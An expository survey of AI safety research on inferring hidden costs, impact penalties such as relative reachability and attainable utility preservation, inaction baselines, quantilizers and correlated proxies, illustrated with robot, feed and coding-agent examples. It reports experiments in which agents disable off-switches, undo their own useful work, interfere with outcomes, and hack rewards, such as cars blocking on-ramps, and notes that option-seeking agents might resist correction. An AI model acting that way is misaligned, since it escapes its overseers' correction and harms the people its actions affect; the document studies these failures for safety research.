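Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone cannot determine their reward. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer knows only the behaviour p(R), and for any reward, some planner produces exactly that behaviour. More observation does not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

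Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour would not tell us what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. If we reverse the reward and use a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish someone who loves watching videos from someone who hates it and always acts against her own wishes. Some absurd explanations are probably even simpler than the true one, such as that the person wants nothing and happens to behave this way.

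We cannot learn from behaviour alone when it reflects what people want, so we have to make an assumption. If the teenager sets a limit on her viewing each morning and overrides it each night, we have to decide which choice to count. Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions, and a fairly small set may be enough. For vases, it seems safe to assume that people usually avoid breaking things they value, but for compulsive viewing, our conclusion about what the person wants depends largely on the assumption we choose.

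Inferring the cost from behaviour also fails when people cannot see the harm. If a feed shortens users' attention spans too slowly for them to notice, they behave the same whether or not they would mind, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen. People want it in the air, but it is there whatever they do, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can even permit an unseen harm, because it treats whatever experts do as acceptable, including harm they cause without knowing it.

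Even a learned objective that is nearly always right can be dangerous to optimise. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas's summary of a 2025 conference paper, gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can take many forms, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 1,000 forms that do not overlap, at least one makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data. If the learned reward overrated that form by 10 points, its average error would rise by at most 0.01. A policy trained on this reward could then give the harmful answer every time.

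The paper proves that if enough bad policies behave in completely different ways, no choice of training data can rule out this kind of failure. A similar result holds when chatbots are trained on human preferences in the usual way, with a penalty for large departures from the original model. These are worst-case results, like Cross and colleagues' thin spike, and Lukas notes that neural networks often do better than the worst case.

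### Choosing a source and how far to trust it

The best source of evidence depends on who could see the harm and whether they could avoid it.

| Suspected harm | Where to look first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A robot enters terrain that its designer never tested | The designer's reward | The robot also avoids good surprises |
| A coding agent deletes a user's old files | The state of the disk | Some files survive only because nobody noticed them |
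| A driverless car splashes pedestrians | The behaviour of careful drivers | They may slow down for other reasons |
| A feed costs teenagers sleep | A language model's suggestions, followed by measurement | Late-night viewing has opposite explanations |
| A feed shortens everyone's attention span | A language model's rough range of possible costs | Nobody's behaviour can confirm or correct it |

After combining the evidence, the team has to decide whether to give the system a single estimate of the cost or a range of possible costs. Suppose the company thinks there is a two-in-three chance that feed C is harmless and a one-in-three chance that its cost is 9. The average cost is 3, so feed C is worth 12 on average and feed B is worth 11. If the company records only the estimate of 3, it will choose feed C and see no reason to investigate further. If it records both possibilities, it can calculate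 that a perfect audit is worth up to 1.7 points. It can also see that feed C might be worth only 6, and choose feed B if it cannot accept that result.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that learns from demonstrations and keeps a probability distribution over possible rules instead of choosing one. The range of possibilities can also include goals that people may have in future, an idea used in some impact penalties. But keeping a range is useful only if the system acts on it, by asking for help, buying a measurement or preferring options with a tolerable worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a system that maximises its expected score behaves as if it had only the average of the possibilities.

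Relying on single estimates of cost becomes riskier as the number of options grows. Suppose 1,000 feeds have the same true cost and each estimate has a typical random error of 1 point. The lowest estimate will be about 3.2 points too low. A recommender that searches millions of options will find even larger underestimates.

A broad prior is therefore better when the situation is unfamiliar, the harm could be severe or irreversible, or somebody is available to answer questions. A confident estimate is better when there is plenty of relevant evidence and mistakes would do little harm. For example, if a family has walked across its living room thousands of times, a cleaning robot can reasonably assume that it may drive over the carpet. If it avoided everything the family might object to, it would leave most of the floor dirty.

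## Penalising impact when no one can say which changes are harmful

A cleaning robot can infer that it is allowed to drive over a carpet if the family walks on it every day, but it may have no such evidence about the boxes in the attic. An impact penalty, which is meant for such cases, reduces the robot's reward when it changes the world or what can still be done in it. The penalty relies on Amodei and colleagues' assumption that changes nobody asked for are bad on average.

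Most proposals replace the observed reward with

R − λ × d(present state, baseline state).

The baseline is the state to compare with, d measures how far the present state deviates from it, and the weight λ is the number of points to give up to avoid each unit of deviation. This makes d a proxy for harm that doesn't require surveys or complaints.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains why deducting reward for side effects works better than banning them. A robot that must never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. If it loses some reward for side effects instead, making the omelette can still be worth breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase is not worth breaking the vase. The paper treats the baseline and the deviation measure as separate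 choices, because each can cause its own kinds of bad behaviour.

### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as the agent found it. This works if only the agent causes change. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent has an unrelated goal, and taking the dish off the belt doesn't affect how quickly it can reach that goal. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent is penalised for a change it didn't cause. With two of the study's three deviation measures, agents learned to take the dish off the belt. Preventing a change that would have happened anyway is called interference.

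The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own useful work. In another grid, an agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the 20-step episode. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step and the agent rescues the vase with 17 steps left. Leaving the vase safe earns 50 − 17 = 33 points. If the agent puts the vase back and it breaks three steps after the rescue, the agent earns 50 − 3 = 47 points. Agents in the experiment did put the vase back under most versions of the penalty.

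The stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing on that step. The agent incurs the penalty for rescuing the vase once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by breaking the vase afterwards.

This comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would not save it either. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout. The agent uses a model of the world to simulate doing nothing for many steps, once after its proposed action and once after no action, and compares the two futures.

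In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate a problem that rollouts create, using an agent that has to go to a shop. When the agent opens the front door, the rollout predicts that the wind will blow in and knock over a vase, so the agent receives the penalty immediately. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the penalty, so the agent leaves the door open. The ordinary inaction baseline handles this case correctly because it compares the outcome with one in which the agent never opens the door. A baseline that removes the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt therefore also removes the incentive to close the door.

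### How to measure the deviation

Counting the things that have changed would treat a box moved one square as equal to a box wedged in a corner for good. Most measures therefore compare what the agent can still do. Let N be the number of steps an agent needs to get from state x to state y, and define

reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves.

This is 1 if x and y are the same state and 0 if the agent can never get from one to the other. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reach of about 0.90. The unreachability measure is

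d = 1 − reach(present state, baseline state).

The unreachability penalty takes its highest value, 1, after any irreversible change, regardless of size. It therefore gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to avoid breaking the next 99. In the grid where a box blocks the short path, the agent cannot fully undo either move: pushing the box into the corner is irreversible, and pushing it right leaves the agent on the wrong side of it. Agents with this penalty pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines.

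Relative reachability compares access to every possible state:

d = average over all states s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(present, s), 0).

Pushing the box into the corner cuts off every state in which the box is somewhere else, while pushing it right cuts off far fewer. With this measure, agents chose the longer, safer path.

The measure responds to the size of the damage, but unevenly. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, each either intact or broken, and ignore discounting. Breaking one vase makes half of all arrangements unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and after ten it is about 0.999, so the other 90 are hardly protected. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, which could correct this, but someone would have to choose or learn the weights. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, so a world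 with a million states needs a trillion comparisons.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, extra goals that serve only to measure impact. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define Qᵢ(s, a) as the total reward the agent could still collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they give the agent

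R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals. Later versions divide by the number of goals instead, so the penalty is an average change.

The penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, so the agent incurs it for gaining ability as well as for losing it. Gains are included because an agent about to be switched off can greatly increase what it can achieve by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. The drawback is that the agent also has less reason to make improvements that would help everybody.

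AUP penalises reversible changes only slightly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves that if auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in at most k steps, the best achievable total differs between those states by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.97 and k is 2, that is about 2 points, while an irreversible change could change the total by up to 33.

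The future-task method gives a bonus for keeping options instead of a penalty for losing them. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper supposes that the agent will get an unknown second task in the same world, which is to reach some goal state i. The bonus is

β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability of task i, Vᵢ is γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach that goal, and β sets the importance of future tasks. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. An agent with this bonus takes the sushi off the belt, because it might later get a task that involves sushi. To prevent this, the researchers run an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. If the real agent needs n steps to reach a goal and the imaginary one needs n′, the bonus uses γ^max(n, n′). Where the baseline agent could never reach the goal because the sushi is gone,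 n′ is infinite and saving the sushi earns nothing. In worlds without randomness, the paper proves that this removes every incentive to interfere, and that the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

The paper's experiments counted unwanted behaviours per episode. In the last grid, the agent collects two coins that are partly blocked by two boxes.

| Bonus | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box in corner | Boxes stuck near coins |
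|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents calculated the bonus exactly, but doing so took too much memory in a version with three boxes and three coins. In that version, an agent using a neural-network approximation still left 1.04 boxes stuck per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus. The agent using the approximation also broke the vase in about one episode in eight.

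Researchers have not settled on one combination of baseline and penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only losses, averaged over several value functions, even though AUP's inventors had argued that gains should be penalised too.

### A vase and ten auxiliary goals

Suppose a robot earns 10 points by taking a short path that breaks a vase and 9 by going round it. An AUP penalty uses ten auxiliary goals. Breaking the vase lowers what the robot could achieve on two of them by 5 points each and does not affect the other eight, so the average change is (5 + 5)/10 = 1. If the long path changes none of them, the scores are

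short path: 10 − λ, long path: 9.

The long path scores higher once λ exceeds 1. If none of the ten goals involves the vase, the short path scores 10 whatever λ is, so raising λ does not protect the vase.

Random goals make such a gap less likely but do not rule it out. If each goal has a 20% chance of involving the vase, there is about an 11% chance that none of ten goals involves it, and about a 0.1% chance with 30 goals. In a small grid, researchers can draw a random reward for every state, so almost every auxiliary goal depends slightly on the vase. If the robot's cameras or internal description leave out the vase, adding more goals does not help.

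In practice, the long path changes something too. Suppose its average penalty is 0.88, perhaps because the robot has to move some chairs. The long path then scores 9 − 0.88λ, and standing still scores 0. The long path is best only if λ is between about 8.3 and 10.2. The robot breaks the vase if λ is lower and does nothing if λ is higher. If the long path's penalty is 0.9 or more, no value of λ makes the robot take the long path.

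### When keeping options open is the right policy

The usual argument for AUP is that an agent that can still pursue many goals can probably still pursue the right one. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) makes this precise as a delayed specification game. A human knows the true reward function, while the agent knows only a probability distribution over candidates. The agent learns nothing more until a random time t, when the human reveals the true function and the agent starts to pursue it. Similarly, a taxi driver without a passenger does well to wait where many likely trips would be easy to start.

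The paper asks what the agent should do before time t. Let R̄(s) be the average of the candidate rewards in state s, and let V̄(s) be the average, over the same candidates, of the most the agent could collect from s onwards. Apart from a scaling factor, Theorem 2.7 says that the expected value of a policy is

E[ Σ γ^i R̄(sᵢ) for the steps i before t ] + E[ γ^t V̄(s_t) ].

The best policy balances the first term, which is the reward the agent expects to collect before it learns its goal, against the second, which is its ability to pursue whatever that goal turns out to be.

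If the human has the same chance p of revealing the goal on every step, Theorem 2.9 gives a simpler rule. The agent should act as if its reward were

(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V̄(s),

with the discount factor γ reduced to (1 − p)γ. We can also write this reward as R̄(s) minus a penalty for lost ability, measured against what the agent could have done under a baseline policy. The weight on that penalty is p/(1 − p), which plays the part of λ. If the agent expects to wait ten steps, p is 0.1 and the weight is 0.11. For a wait of 1,000 steps, it is 0.001. Even a small weight can matter, since V̄ adds up rewards over the whole future.

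The choice of feeds shows how much depends on p. Suppose feed C changes users' habits so deeply that the company can never go back to feed B. The company thinks there is a two-in-three chance that feed C is harmless and worth 15 points a day, and otherwise it is worth 6. Choosing feed C now earns an average of 12 a day, or 1,200 points over 100 days. If the company shows feed B and learns after 50 days whether feed C is harmless, it earns 11 a day until then. After that, it can switch if feed C is harmless and stay if it is not, for an average of 13.7 a day. Waiting is therefore better, with a total of about 1,233. If the company would not find out until after about day 62, choosing feed C at once is better.

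If nobody ever learns the truth, feed B earns 1,100 and feed C 1,200, and keeping the option open has no value. This matches the theorem, under which the agent can do no better than maximise R̄ as the expected wait grows without limit. The delayed specification game therefore does not justify an impact penalty for a cost that is never observed. The original assumption, that unrequested change is bad on average, could still justify one, because an expected harm lowers R̄ itself. But the case for the penalty would then depend entirely on that assumption, and an error in it would not be corrected later.

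Many hidden costs are missing only from the training data. The company may learn of them later from a study or a court case, and the argument then applies if the company can still redirect the system. Turner and colleagues point out that the company can lose this ability. An agent that seeks the ability to pursue many goals might also resist correction, because the theorem rewards gains in ability, whereas AUP penalises them. They say that they have not derived AUP or any other existing penalty as a solution to the game.

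The researchers tested whether AUP scores well by the game's standard. In two grids, they trained one agent on the plain reward and another with AUP, then switched both to a new goal after ten steps. Over 1,000 random goals in the grid with the box, the AUP agent did better on 78%, with a median advantage of 10.3 points. In the other grid, where the agent might bump into a walking person, the AUP agent did better on only 49%, and the median difference was about zero. The researchers could not explain why the results differed between the grids.

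When the new goal was to finish the task without the side effect, the AUP agent led by 472 and 495 points in the two grids, as expected of a method designed for those tests. When the new goal was instead to cause the side effect, it fell behind by only 2 and 20 points, because its caution had left both options open.

### Results in grids and in SafeLife

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli had earlier changed one part of AUP at a time and run each version in five grids, where an agent could wedge a box in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to somebody.

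| Method | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the world | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
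| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The version without a model failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1 point, although being switched off would lose all 250.

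Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass every test with AUP's design choices. The table is therefore better evidence about baselines than about whether to measure impact using states or auxiliary goals. In the box grid, five random auxiliary goals were enough. Above λ = 1, the agent never finished its task in grids where reaching the goal ended the episode, because finishing left it unable to pursue any auxiliary goal and so incurred the full penalty.

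Each of these grids has one side effect, which the designers placed there. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a less predictable test from Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent builds patterns in marked squares or removes red cells. Its reward does not depend on the nearby green patterns, which fall apart easily. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random. At the end, the side-effect score measures how far the cells of each colour are from where they would have been without the agent. Because the yellow growth is random, the comparison averages over 1,000 later states.

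Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state.

| Task | λ | Task completed | Green disturbance | Yellow disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build, no spawners | 0 | 48% | 35% | – |
| | 1 | 42% | 21% | – |
| | 2 | 27% | 13% | – |
| Remove, with spawners | 0 | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| | 0.5 | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| | 1 | 29% | 10% | 87% |

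Without spawners, the penalty made the agents safer but reduced their performance. With spawners, it made them destroy yellow cells that would have grown anyway, the same interference as in the sushi restaurant. On a third task, where the agent only had to reach an exit, a λ of 0.1 cut the success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage.

AUP did better in SafeLife, with a single auxiliary goal that nobody chose for its relevance. For each run, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli let an agent wander at random and trained a network to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. They spent a million steps learning how well the agent could pursue that reward, then trained a new agent on the real task. They raised λ slowly from 0.001 to 0.1 during this training, because a large λ at the start would have taught the agent to stand still.

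| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

It is surprising that a safer agent also earns more reward, because a penalty cannot raise the reward of an agent that already has the best possible policy for earning it. The researchers suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning. If so, the gain depended on the agents being imperfectly trained.

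The results were sensitive to the number of auxiliary goals and to the final λ. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the agent with one auxiliary goal earned a reward of 30.9 with a side-effect score of 2.19, compared with 31.4 and 4.25 without a penalty. With four goals the reward fell to 9.6 and the side-effect score rose to 3.77, and with eight the agent earned almost nothing. More goals had helped in the small grids, and the researchers had no explanation for the reversal. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the reward to 12.1, and at 5 the agent stopped moving.

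The agents in the table were also tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, a 16-number summary of the screen gave the best balance between side effects and reward, cutting side effects by 22% with almost no change in reward. In the levels without spawners, the simple starting-state penalty disturbed fewer green cells than AUP on two of the three tasks, but earned less reward. The results in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* show that AUP can reduce change, but they don't show that it can tell harmful changes from harmless ones, because the paper counts every disturbance of a green cell as harm.

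### Objections and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that none of the existing baselines or deviation measures is satisfactory. They first note that doing nothing can be dangerous. If a driverless car on a motorway does nothing, it crashes. When impact is measured against that crash, spilling coffee over the passengers counts as a very small change, and letting go of the wheel may even count as the least disruptive action.

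Krakovna and colleagues reply that a baseline is supposed to represent what happens by default, safe or not, so that the agent isn't blamed for events it did not cause. This answer works well for the sushi example but poorly for the car, because a system that has taken over the driving is responsible for the crash that follows if it stops controlling the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but then someone has to design a safe default for each task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal, which compares an agent's performance with that of one that hands every decision to a human.

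Offsetting is harder to fix than the conveyor belt example suggests. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method keeps the ordinary inaction baseline, so that the agent closes the door, and relies on the designer to keep rewarding the agent while the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. The reward also gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off after it has finished, and many tasks have no clear end. They would instead use a diagram of causes and effects to let the agent undo changes it made on the way to the goal, such as opening the door, but not consequences of the goal itself, such as the vase surviving. This requires a correct diagram, and they leave tasks without a distinct goal state as an open problem.

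In a chaotic world, almost any action has large consequences. A robot that crosses a street may alter next month's weather, so a penalty based on exact states would discourage all movement. A better predictor makes this worse because it captures more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over disturbances unrelated to the agent. Next month's weather would be about as likely to be wet whether or not the robot crossed, so crossing would have almost no measured impact. SafeLife's scoring does something similar with its 1,000 states, but only to evaluate agents, not to train them.

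A larger difficulty is that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction produces 10 kilograms of poison and another, equally productive, produces 30 kilograms of oxygen. Whatever the value of λ, the system chooses the poison if it runs the plant at all. If it discovered a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage that too. AUP can take value into account if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that involve clean air, but a designer who can do that already has some idea of which changes are harmful.

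The remaining objections concern details that matter a lot in practice. An inaction rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after its next action, so a robot that jumps never gets to land in the simulation. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead. They also warn against the common advice to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. In the example where the robot has to move chairs, lowering λ from 12 to 8 takes the robot straight from standing still to breaking the vase. Overman and Bayati's method of adjusting λ during use avoids this guesswork, but only where somebody observes the harm.

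*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal (2026)* raises a different objection, that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options rather than those of the people it affects. Suppose a delivery robot parks in front of a wheelchair ramp. It can drive away at any time, so its own abilities hardly change and the penalty is tiny, but a person who needs the ramp cannot get into the building. Including other people's goals and abilities in the calculation would help, but the system would then need a model of those people, which is much of what the penalty was meant to avoid needing.

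Several of these problems become less serious if a large penalty leads to a question instead of a deduction from the reward. Lindner and colleagues propose that a system could ask its designer for feedback when its measured impact is high. The designer could then approve the oxygen and refuse the poison. A false alarm would take a little of the designer's time, but the system could still do the useful thing.

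### What "doing nothing" means for a feed

A coding agent has a clear do-nothing baseline, which is the user's disk as it would be if the agent had not run. Software can compare the actual disk with this baseline file by file. Irreversibility is a reasonable guide to harm for such an agent, since a user can usually recover from an unwanted edit but not from a deleted folder with no backup. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard called POLAR that blocks an agent's actions when they are hard to reverse.

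For a feed with a billion users, the size of the impact depends on what "doing nothing" means. If it means a blank screen, every video shown counts as an impact, and the penalty mostly measures how much people use the app. If it means a chronological feed, the baseline is another policy with effects of its own. In the 2020 election experiments, a chronological feed reduced uncivil content and increased content from untrustworthy sources.

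If the company uses its present ranking as the baseline, it counts all existing harm as zero. Suppose a group of teenagers loses 60 minutes of sleep a night because of the present feed. They would lose 30 minutes with one new version and 90 with another. Both versions differ from the baseline by 30 minutes, so a penalty on any change in sleep would be the same for both.

A stepwise inaction baseline would compare each video with an empty slot. If a user watches 400 videos a day and each delays sleep by 9 seconds, together they delay it by an hour, but the company would have to detect 9-second effects to notice. The comparison would also take the user's habits as given. A user who has learned to open the app at 1 a.m. will open it again tonight whatever the next video is, so the baseline already includes most of the harm.

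AUP has a further problem with a feed, because the feed achieves its goals through its users. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to get people to watch random mixtures of topics. A teenager awake at 3 a.m. makes nearly all of these goals easier to achieve, so keeping her up increases the feed's ability to achieve them. A penalty only for lost ability would not discourage this, while a penalty for any change would discourage it but would equally discourage helping a heavy user to stop.

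The most practical comparison is probably a group of randomly chosen users who keep an older ranking while everyone else gets the new one. With a billion users, 1% is ten million people, enough to detect very small differences in anything the company records. But the new ranking will affect this group too, because video makers will adapt to what the other 99% see. If the new ranking rewards longer and more gripping videos, the comparison group will also be watching them.

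## Assuming the worst and limiting optimisation

One way to justify the weight of an impact penalty is to base it on the most harm a unit of change could do. Pessimistic rules start from a similar limit on harm and pick the option with the best guaranteed result. They don't need an estimate of the actual harm, but each relies on an assumption that the reward data cannot confirm.

### The largest cost and the distance from the present feed

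Suppose the company knows that feed A, the present one, has no side-effect cost, and that any new feed might have a cost of up to 10 points. The minimax-optimal choice is then feed A, as with rewards that never appear. Under the same rule, the company would reject any new feed that did not earn at least 10 points more than feed A.

The company can do better if it can assume that small changes do little harm. Suppose the harm is at most 1.5 points per unit of distance from feed A, and feeds B and C are 1 and 6 units away.

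| Feed | Observed reward | Distance from A | Highest possible cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| C | 15 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Feed B now wins, and it is also the best choice, with a true value of 11. The limit doesn't have to be precise, because any figure between 0.6 and 2 points per unit leads to feed B. A lower figure leads to feed C and a higher one to feed A.

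The company has learned nothing new about the cost, so the whole improvement comes from the assumption about distance. It has to defend both the limit and its measure of distance. The share of videos that differ between two feeds would be a poor measure. The sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues analysed changed hardly any of the videos people saw, yet late-night use rose. A distance based on viewing after midnight would have detected that increase, but it would miss harms unrelated to the time of day.

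Past updates are probably the best evidence of how much harm an update can add per unit of distance. If the company has measured the harm from several of them, it can divide each increase in harm by the distance moved. The largest ratio is only a lower bound on the limit, since the next update may be worse than any so far. If the ratios vary wildly, the distance measure is probably wrong.

### Quantilizers

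A quantilizer can help when a team has no good measure of distance but has a source of behaviour that it trusts on average, such as the choices of human editors. It treats this source as a trusted distribution D, ranks the possible actions by observed reward, and samples at random from the top fraction q of D. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces this idea by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. One of its motivating examples is a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

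The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling it to add up to 1 multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a. If no cost is negative, then

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ D(a)C(a)/q = (expected cost under D)/q.

Suppose the editors choose feed A 90% of the time, feed B 9% and feed C 1%, and q is 0.1. The top tenth of the distribution contains all the choices of feeds B and C, so the quantilizer shows feed B 90% of the time and feed C 10%. Then

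- reward: 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 15 = 12.3
- cost: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8
- true value: 12.3 − 1.8 = 10.5.

Full maximisation would show only feed C, which has a true value of 6, whereas the editors' choices have an average true value of 10.05. The average cost of the editors' choices is 0.18, so the quantilizer, which samples from the top tenth of them, has an expected cost of at most ten times that, or 1.8. It reaches this bound because all the cost lies in the top tenth.

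The company can use the same bound to choose q. It needs the rewards and a single measurement, the average cost of the editors' choices.

| q | Reward | Highest possible cost | Guaranteed value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copy the editors) | 10.23 | 0.18 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| 0.2 | 11.15 | 0.9 | 10.25 | 10.25 |
| 0.1 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 12.6 | 3.6 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 18 | −3 | 6 |

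If the editors' average cost were above 0.23, no value of q would have a better guarantee than copying them.

Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy with this kind of guarantee. If the company knows only that the average cost is 0.18, the worst case is that a single action causes all of it. For example, feed C might have a cost of 18 points each time and the others none. The damage then depends on how many times more often the system takes that action than the editors do. A quantilizer limits this ratio to 1/q for every action and reaches the limit on the actions with the highest reward.

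Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers rewards that can omit benefits as well as harms. An unrecorded benefit of feed A could then cancel an unrecorded harm of feed C in the editors' average, so a low average would no longer limit the harm. If the missing term can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the trusted distribution has any guarantee. If only the harm has a limit, either copying or full maximisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing. Quantilizers therefore suit cases where the reward omits only harms, such as lost sleep or splashed pedestrians.

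Carey tested the method on three simulated games with faulty rewards, by training networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three, the quantilizers had a higher true score than an agent trained to maximise the faulty reward. But they did somewhat worse than a network that imitated all the demonstrations in two of the games, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. This may be because the networks only approximate a real quantilizer, but any practical system would have the same problem.

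### Repeated choices and harmful habits

The factor of 1/q applies to each choice, and it can multiply over a series of choices. Suppose a user comes to harm only after getting feed C three nights in a row. When the editors choose the feed, the chance of this over any three nights is 0.01³, or one in a million. When a quantilizer chooses afresh each night, the chance is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so the harm is 1,000 times as likely. Costs that add up from night to night stay within the original factor of 10.

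The company could instead quantilize over whole 100-night plans, which keeps the factor at 10 for the entire series. But the best tenth of the editors' plans would earn only about 10.4 points a night, compared with 12.3 for choosing afresh each night, because good and bad nights average out within a plan. MIRI lists repeated games as a known weakness of ordinary quantilizers.

The bound also depends on the average cost of the starting distribution. If the editors' usual choices already have an average cost to users of 3 points, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees only that the average cost will not exceed 30. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing with taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. This doesn't require inspecting every apple, but it does require knowing that the heap is mostly good, which raises the essay's question of where such trusted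 distributions come from.

For a coding agent, the commands that experienced engineers type are a plausible source for the base distribution. If one in 100,000 of those commands deletes a file that someone needs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will delete such a file at most once per 1,000 commands on average. That rate might be acceptable, but only if the files are backed up. A suitable source is harder to find for a feed, because the company's records of what it has shown people come from a system already trained on watch time.

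### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also measure departures from trusted behaviour, which they call the base policy. They argue that designers choose a reward because it correlates with what they want under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. They call the observed reward R an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true objective U over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising R produces a policy with a lower true value than the base policy. This definition covers hidden costs because it applies whatever the reason R and U differ.

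One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Under normal driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic move freely but left drivers on the ramps unable to move.

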